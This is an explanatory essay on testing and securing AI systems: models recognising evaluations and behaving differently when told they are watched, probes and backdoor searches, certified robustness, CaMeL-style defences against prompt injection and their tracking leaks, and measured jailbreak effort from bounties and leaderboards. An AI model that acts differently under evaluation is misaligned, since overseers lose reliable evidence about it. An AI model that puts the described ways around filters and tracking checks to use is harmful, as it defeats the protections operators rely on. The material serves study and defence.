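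The same group tested whether such cues change behaviour by sending 200 harmful prompts to 35 models with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. The share fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that someone would grade the answer, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use. Their experiment shows that descriptions affect behaviour, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because the models complied slightly less often when told that the situation was real than when told that the answer would be graded.

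Researchers can count how often models mention being tested instead of asking them about it. Li's group cite two reports that do this. In a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower limits on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

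Developers can compare these rates with the rate in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, apart from a jailbreak test, the Beam language model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real traffic. The report adds that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. More realistic tests may help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic it is.

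### What access to a model's internals adds

A tester who can read a model's internals can look for a failure before it appears in the outputs. The teams in the IARPA programme searched for backdoors either by looking for statistical oddities in the parameters or by working backwards from the model to a trigger that would change its behaviour. The first approach is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. The second takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues consider both inadequate for today's large language models, because the possible triggers are too many and too subtle.

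To study evaluation awareness, researchers use linear probes, which calculate a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal values. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models using 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an evaluator. In every model, a probe on at least one layer separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Nayan's group found, mainly in two small models, that rewording could make the models' own answers worse than chance while probes still distinguished tests from real use almost perfectly. A probe can therefore reveal information that questioning the model does not.

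It is less certain what a probe has detected. Conversations and benchmark questions differ in format as well as purpose, and Nayan's group cite evidence that ordinary probes mostly track format. In experiments by Heidari's group, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the probe scores hardly predicted which replies showed it. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

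Changing the internal values gives stronger evidence than reading them. When Heidari's group pushed four of the models towards the test-like side of the probe, the models generally mentioned being tested more often. Other researchers, including a team at Anthropic, have found that weakening such signals changes behaviour relevant to safety. A tester can repeat a test with the signal weakened. If the model then behaves worse, the original result may have been too favourable, provided that the intervention hasn't otherwise damaged the model. If nothing changes, the model may not have been relying on awareness of the test, or it may represent the same information elsewhere. Outside testers usually can't run this check on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't give them access to the internal values.

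## Guarantees from proof and from system design

A tester who can read a model's internals still has to decide where to look, but a guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. One way to get a guarantee is to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the model's answer. Another is to build the surrounding system so that a wrong answer can't do much harm.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier into one that comes with certificates. For a picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method works as follows:

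1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each copy and count the labels. The most common label is the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the ordinary classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.
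4. If $p$ is above one half, convert it into a radius.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture whose straight-line distance from the original is less than $R$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound $p$ is about 0.99, with a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the radius is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues pick the candidate label using a separate sample of 100 copies, so that this choice doesn't distort the count.

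The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the picture, among all those that call at least 99% of the original's noisy copies "cat". The worst case turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance $r$, the share of votes for "cat" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

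In the example, that share is 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and 50% after a move of 1.16. Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the proof needs no information about the network, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing everything about it. By contrast, the noise defence that Popovic's group examined seemed to help only until somebody improved the attack.

The number of samples limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the other labels have a combined probability below about 0.00007. This is the rule of three again, at a stricter confidence level. That bound caps the radius at about 3.8 times $\sigma$, even for a classifier that labels every picture a cat and so can't be attacked. Ten times as many samples raise the cap only to about 4.3 times $\sigma$.

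More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
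| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small for photographs of this size. A distance of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by 8/255 each, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255, the usual limit on ImageNet, moves the photograph a distance of about 6.1.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is only an upper bound. On ImageNet the gap between them is still wide. The network that Huang's group trained in 2026 kept an accuracy of 56% under attacks within the 4/255 limit, but nobody has proved that figure, and the 2019 certificates cover only much smaller changes. The comparison is unfair to smoothing because its network is seven years older. The theorem works with any classifier, so a network that classifies noisy images more accurately can be certified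 against larger changes without any new mathematics.

Certificates also take a lot of computation. With 100,000 samples per picture, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and Cohen's group certified only 500 photographs. Getting an answer without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples. But the smoothed classifier declines to answer if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of the photographs with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote so close to a tie that the classifier declines to answer.

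### Bound propagation

An older family of methods examines the network itself. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could have after an allowed change, then calculates the possible range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the right label's score stays above all the others throughout the final ranges, no allowed change can alter the answer. Unlike smoothing, this gives a certificate with no chance of sampling error.

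The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes $a+b$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes $a-b$, which lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2. The next layer subtracts the second result from the first. The result is $2b$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but a method that tracks only the two ranges gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. If the network's answer changes when this value falls below 0.7, the method can't certify the input, even though no attack exists. The excess tends to grow with every layer.

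Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues quote one such method's developers, who reported that many of the network's weights became zero. Exact methods avoid overly wide ranges by checking every case, but as of 2019 they had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and neither kind of method had certified a network good enough for ImageNet.

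### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes it specifies. A certificate for straight-line distances below 1.16 gives no protection if somebody rotates the picture or pastes an object over it, since either change would usually produce a picture much further than that from the original.

The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every picture a cat gets the largest certified radius the sample size allows, even on pictures of dogs. Test accuracy can reveal such an obvious fault, but on a new picture the user knows only that the answer is stable. If a dishonest trainer has trained the classifier to mislabel most noisy copies of a chosen picture, smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

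Researchers can certify other kinds of change by choosing other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the theorem and uses it to bound the effect of wrong labels in the training data. Researchers can use the same reasoning to certify a filter for prompts to a language model, randomly omitting words instead of adding noise.

Suppose the filter judges a 100-word prompt by looking at many random selections of 10 words and taking a majority vote. If an attacker replaces any three words, about 73% of selections avoid all three, so the attacker can change at most 27% of the votes. The majority therefore can't change if at least 78% of selections are judged "harmful". But if the attacker can replace 20 words, fewer than 10% of selections avoid them all, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a certificate.

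The guarantee for three words holds, but it doesn't cover the changes that jailbreaks make. Someone who rewrites a forbidden request as role-play replaces nearly all the words and keeps the meaning. A certificate against jailbreaks would need exact definitions of "the same meaning" and "harmful", which nobody has. A filter that sees only ten scattered words at a time will also misjudge many ordinary prompts.

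### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Exact guarantees are easier to get for the program around a language model than for the model itself. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model will remain vulnerable. They require the system to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger any harmful action once the model has read it.

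CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this rule to prompt injection. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. In outline, it works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a short program that carries it out.
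2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools, such as email.
3. When the program needs something from a web page or a message, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy can forbid payments to an account number that came from a web page.

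Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A planning model sets out the steps, which are to read the calendar, format the result, and email it to the boss's address. Even if an attacker has planted instructions in a calendar entry and takes over the second model completely, the email still goes to the boss, because the planning model fixed the address before the calendar was opened. But the attacker can change the email's contents.

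The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an injection add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left defences of this kind out of their re-tests.

### What the protection costs

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo showed much better security than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much larger loss when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They used 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and repeated everything three times. Their own system, Randori, works on similar principles.

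| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

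The totals for CaMeL are lower because some of its runs didn't finish. With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates in the table are uncertain by about 19 to 27 points in either direction. But the drop was large for both models, and Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where another system of this type completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of those tasks. Many useful tasks require actions that the policies forbid, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

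Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks before any policy applied. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan never used. For example, if a user asks for a summary of recent payments, the plan contains no payment, so injected text can't cause one. The policy checks blocked only a few more attacks and ruled out almost half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. These figures probably understate the value of the checks, since the attacks came with the benchmark and weren't designed to get around CaMeL.

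One successful attack on CaMeL without policies shows how the separation can fail. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out any instruction in the file. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but whoever had written the file controlled what it did.

### Gaps in the tracking

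Tags protect a system only if the interpreter tracks information everywhere it goes. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL fails to do this. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable never changes, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can send an email that depends on the variable.

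A second leak comes from the loop that lets CaMeL try again after an error. The secret can determine whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks information. Each attempt can therefore reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and twenty answers are enough to identify any whole number up to a million. A non-malicious plan is unlikely to contain code that exploits either leak, but either leak would invalidate a claim that the system can never reveal a secret.

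Garby's group responded by designing a small programming language in which every value carries a tag and every operation passes it on. They proved that secret or untrusted values can't affect results that are supposed to be independent of them, except through whether the program finishes, and they checked the proof with a program called Lean. The theorem also covers programs that a language model writes while the system is running, and it applies to the software that actually calls the model. Because the theorem doesn't assume that the model behaves well, it guarantees nothing about the model itself, only about the system that uses it.

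The theorem still depends on developers tagging each source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. It also lets a plan "endorse" an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted. Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2% without endorsement, but endorsement made both successful attacks in the table possible. The user had asked Randori to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different bill. A system that tracks only where information comes from cannot tell a real bill from a false one in the same file. CaMeL's developers treat such cases as outside the threat model.

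Systems that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A planner that must not see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write every branch of its plan in advance. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could no longer add actions, but could still influence which branch the system took, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Policies are little help here, because a click on the same point could close a window or delete a file.

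### When a robust model is unnecessary

CaMeL accepts a vulnerable model and limits the damage. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 paper which argues that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model. The argument starts with a comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $q$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

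$$z = qA$$

With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. Real robust models usually lose more than this 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel measured an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which would be justified only if more than about 8% of inputs were attacks. This comparison leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model.

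The result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors, as Raff's group acknowledge. A bank may recover some of the money it lends by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has sent abroad. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

$$z = \frac{kqA}{1-q+kq}$$

For $k=10$ and attacks on 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having if its accuracy is above about 86%. For $k=100$, it is worth having even at 48%.

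The second part of the argument is that attacks on models are rare because attackers have easier options. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers can change the diagnosis in a patient's record instead of altering a scan so that a model misclassifies it. Where attacks are likely, ordinary measures may be cheaper than a robust model. A company can require customers to register, check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, or retrain often so that old attacks stop working. In one of the eight cases that Raff's group reviewed, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff's group proposed replacing face recognition with cryptographic keys issued to people who register in person.

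In another of the cases, however, Raff and colleagues see a robust model as one of the few workable remedies. Researchers got malicious files past an antivirus program by adding text that the program associated with harmless software, and because the company sells the program to the public, any attacker can study a copy at home. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other firms' products, and think other companies should plan for them in the long term.

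The comparison of costs is sound, but it depends most on the attack rates, which Raff's group guessed for each situation. The rate can also rise quickly once people learn that they can gain from an attack, as it did in the hypothetical parcel depot. The argument is weaker for language models that read web pages and email, because planting text there takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the model. The recommendation to change the system around the model still applies, and CaMeL is an example of such a change.

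### Layers that fail together

Many operators combine several imperfect defences. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, they both miss only 0.01%. If the failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$0.01^2 + \rho\times 0.01\times 0.99$$

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
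| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two filters' failures makes both fail together eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Some correlation is likely because developers often train filters on the same collections of known attacks, so an unfamiliar kind of attack may get past all of them.

An attacker can weaken the protection from two filters even if their failures are independent. Suppose each filter misses 1% of attacks, and the first is a public product that the attacker can run privately. Out of 100,000 prompts, about 1,000 get past the first filter, and the attacker sends only those to the real system. The second filter misses about ten of them. So 1% of the attacks that arrive succeed, as if the first filter weren't there. An attacker who gets feedback from both filters can search directly for a prompt that evades both.

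In the computer-use experiments by Foerster and colleagues, the system can compare the perception model's report with the web page's underlying code, or use a second model to check whether the report fits the screenshot. Both checks rely on the fact that attacks often fail to transfer between very different models. The group still built an attack in which the screenshot, the page's code and the perception model's report all looked legitimate. The attacker had aimed to make these sources agree, which the checks treated as a sign of safety.

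By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 30,000 attacks without a failure to confirm that two filters together miss only 0.01% of attacks, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action adds a different kind of layer, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. The most dependable extra layer never reads the attacker's text. If a bank refuses any payment above $50 from an assistant's account, no wording can get a larger payment through.

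## Measuring the effort an attack takes and wording a robustness claim

A payment limit enforced by ordinary program code can hold against every prompt, but no such limit covers everything a general assistant might write. The assistant's safeguards probably have a gap somewhere, so operators may want to know how much expert time, how many attempts or how much money it takes to find one.

### Safes and encryption keys

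Manufacturers have long sold safes by the effort it takes to open them. In the United States, the testing company UL rates a safe TL-30 if its testers can't get in with 30 minutes of work. The testers have the design drawings and power tools, and the clock runs only while they are using a tool on the safe. Owners use the rating to decide how quickly a guard has to arrive, and don't take it to mean that burglars can never open the safe.

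The comparison with jailbreaks fails because attackers can reuse a jailbreak. A burglar who has spent 30 minutes on one safe needs about as long for the next safe of the same design, but someone who has spent 30 hours finding a jailbreak can use it again in seconds or post it online for others. If finding it costs $14,200 and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14.20 per person. Attackers can also work from home, whereas a burglar has to work on the premises. A company that runs its own model can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but attackers can practise on an open-weight model in private for as long as they like.

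Cryptographers also measure security by effort. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried $10^{18}$ of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but specialists have searched for one in the main published designs for decades. Language models have no equivalent of the extra bit, and Howe's group found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. Estimates of the effort needed to break a language model also come from much shorter searches, often by a few hundred people or fewer.

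### Bounties for breaking Anthropic's filters

Some of the largest published tests are of constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that reads the prompt and another that checks the reply as the model writes it. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to permit and block.

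Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all forbidden requests in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answered with about the same detail.

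One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the filters. A real attacker could still benefit from such a fault, so the result describes the filters better than the whole system. The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

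In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and let anyone attack it. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four participants got past the safeguards on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two programmes involved similar amounts of work but had different results. Both the system and the participants had changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

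*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older filter design with three newer ones that read each reply together with its prompt. Attackers had beaten the older filters partly by getting the model to disguise its answers. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in filters that see only the output. The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

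| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter for prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
| Production version, with a probe of the model's internal values as its first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

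Cunningham and colleagues report that the production version was the most robust of the four, but there were too few failures to establish this. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and a system with that rate would still have one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs improve on the oldest, but not that any one of them is better than the other two.

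### Results from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for each system it had tested. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a method that gets forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model. For requests about biological misuse, finding such a method took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

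The institute describes this as a fortyfold difference in effort, but the two times measure different tasks. The testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying a flaw that was already public, and seven hours developing a new attack. If somebody published the new attack and the company didn't fix the flaw, using it might also take only minutes. The figures therefore show that the testers could find no equally easy public flaw in the second system, which is a real improvement, but not that using a known attack on it would take 40 times as long.

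Effort also varies with the type of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

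FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

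| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

In the easiest field, a universal jailbreak for Grok cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Random combinations alone produced 63 of the jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini, so this kind of search can succeed without expert guidance.

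The $14,200 figure covers only a search through combinations of known techniques. Other people have bypassed the safeguards of both models that resisted that search. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government restricted the model's export, and customers lost access for three weeks. Techzine considers that jailbreak minor because less capable models could find the same security holes. FAR.AI warns that passing its tests doesn't make a model secure.

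### Why measured effort changes

Publishing an attack can reduce the effort it takes to almost nothing. It can also expose other companies' systems, since NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that once a flaw is found in one system, attackers soon exploit it in others that share it. A useful record therefore separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, does this in a draft rating scheme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 for how easy it is to find and another for how easy it is to use. Two further scores cover how much ability it unlocks beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere, and how many kinds of task it works for. The forum advises against relying on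 the scheme while it is still collecting comments.

Automation makes old estimates of attack effort in human hours less useful. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist its attacks. When it finds an attack, it tries many variations to find the most effective one for each situation. An attack that took an expert seven hours in 2025 may take such a program much less time. Human testers are still useful. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI combined automated searches for universal jailbreaks with testing by outside experts, who might try attacks that the automated searches would miss.

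Counting attempts instead of hours avoids part of this problem, because an automated attacker still has to send prompts and the operator can limit how many. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measures how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But an attacker who practises on a similar model may need only a few attempts on the real target.

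The result also depends on who the testers are. Participants in Anthropic's bounty made 569,000 attempts on the system with a first filter that uses little compute and a stronger second one, and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The large number of attempts in the bounty was therefore a poor guide to what other testers could do.

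Total hours can mislead in a similar way. If all 405 people invited to the first bounty had taken part, they would have averaged less than 12 hours each. The universal jailbreak for the system with a single filter took 100 hours to find. Hundreds of people who each give up after a day or two may never find an attack that takes one person 100 hours, however large their combined total. A report on testing should include the longest time any one person or team spent, as well as the total.

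Effort also depends on what counts as success. Sharma's group required answers to all ten questions, while FAR.AI required success on three quarters of the requests in a field, which is easier. A jailbreak may also get a model to answer but make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker may therefore have to work longer to find a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact.

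### Rewriting "the model is robust to jailbreaks"

No amount of testing could support this claim as it stands, but the results for Anthropic's production filters do support a longer one:

> In tests reported in January 2026, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its production filters switched on. They could send any prompts but had no access to the model's parameters. They spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single method got all eight answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. One method worked on more than five questions and took 30 hours to find. The filters flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests. This statement expires at the end of July 2026, or earlier if Anthropic changes the model or the filters, or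 if somebody publishes an attack that works on them.

The system version matters because similar filters had already failed against other experts. The threat model restricts the claim to weapons questions and to attackers who don't have the model's parameters. This restriction is large because the UK institute found that other kinds of request got through much more easily. The claim includes the share of ordinary requests flagged because a filter that blocked everything would pass the same test.

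Readers can better judge the strength of the evidence if they know who the testers were and what budget they had. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the rule of three implies, at 95% confidence, that the rate could still be as high as about one every 580 hours. This assumes similar testers and a constant chance of success in each hour. The second assumption is doubtful if some attacks need 100 hours of uninterrupted effort by one person.

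The expiry date in the example is a judgment. Six months is a reasonable upper limit when automated attackers are improving quickly. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed under European rules to reconsider the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. By the six-month limit, the claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already expired, and anyone who wants to restate it should first rerun the tests with current attacks.

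### Safety cases

Even a careful statement about testing doesn't establish that a system is safe enough to release. Developers can argue for that conclusion with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

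Sharma and colleagues don't present a full safety case, but their reasons for concentrating on universal jailbreaks can supply the first steps of one. A case for releasing a model with strong knowledge of biology might run like this:

1. The main danger is that the model helps someone without expertise to make a weapon.
2. Such a person would need detailed and correct answers to nearly all of a long series of questions, because they couldn't spot mistakes themselves.
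3. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak.
4. Finding one for this system takes skilled people more than a stated amount of work.
5. The people who might cause the harm can't do that much work, and can't get a jailbreak from somebody who has.
6. If a jailbreak spreads anyway, the company will notice and block it before anyone can finish a weapon.

Adversarial testing provides the main evidence for step 4. It can also help with step 6 if the company gives testers a working jailbreak and measures how long its staff take to notice. Testing can refute step 3, for instance if testers get all the answers by combining several narrow jailbreaks. But if they fail, their failure supports step 3 only in proportion to the effort they put in.

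The other steps need different evidence. Step 1 depends on a survey of the possible dangers, and for some models an expert with a single question may be a greater threat than a beginner with fifty. Step 2 is about how people learn laboratory work. The UK institute studied this directly and found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. Step 5 depends on what real attackers can do and whom they know, which intelligence services and police can judge better than testers.

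Step 5 is probably the weakest in this example because jailbreaks are so easy to share. A company could strengthen the case by making each use of a jailbreak risky, as well as making the first discovery difficult. For example, it could require identification from customers and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters. This would restore some of the protection that a guard gives a safe.

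A company might also argue that releasing its model adds little risk because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The capability score in the Frontier Model Forum's draft reflects this idea. The argument can be correct for one model, but if every company relies on it, none has a reason to improve its safeguards. FAR.AI's results show that safeguards already differ widely between models, and an attacker who is refused by one model can move to another.

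### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Providers must ensure that these systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures against adversarial examples, corrupted training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality.

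These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Testing can measure accuracy and expose weak defences against adversarial examples. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, not proof that a system resists every attack. A claim that names the attacker, the budget and the result gives a regulator something specific to assess. Tests of the finished system are less useful against corrupted training data, because a planted trigger can escape any search that a tester has the resources to run. To guard against corrupted data, a provider also needs reliable records of where its data and components came from.

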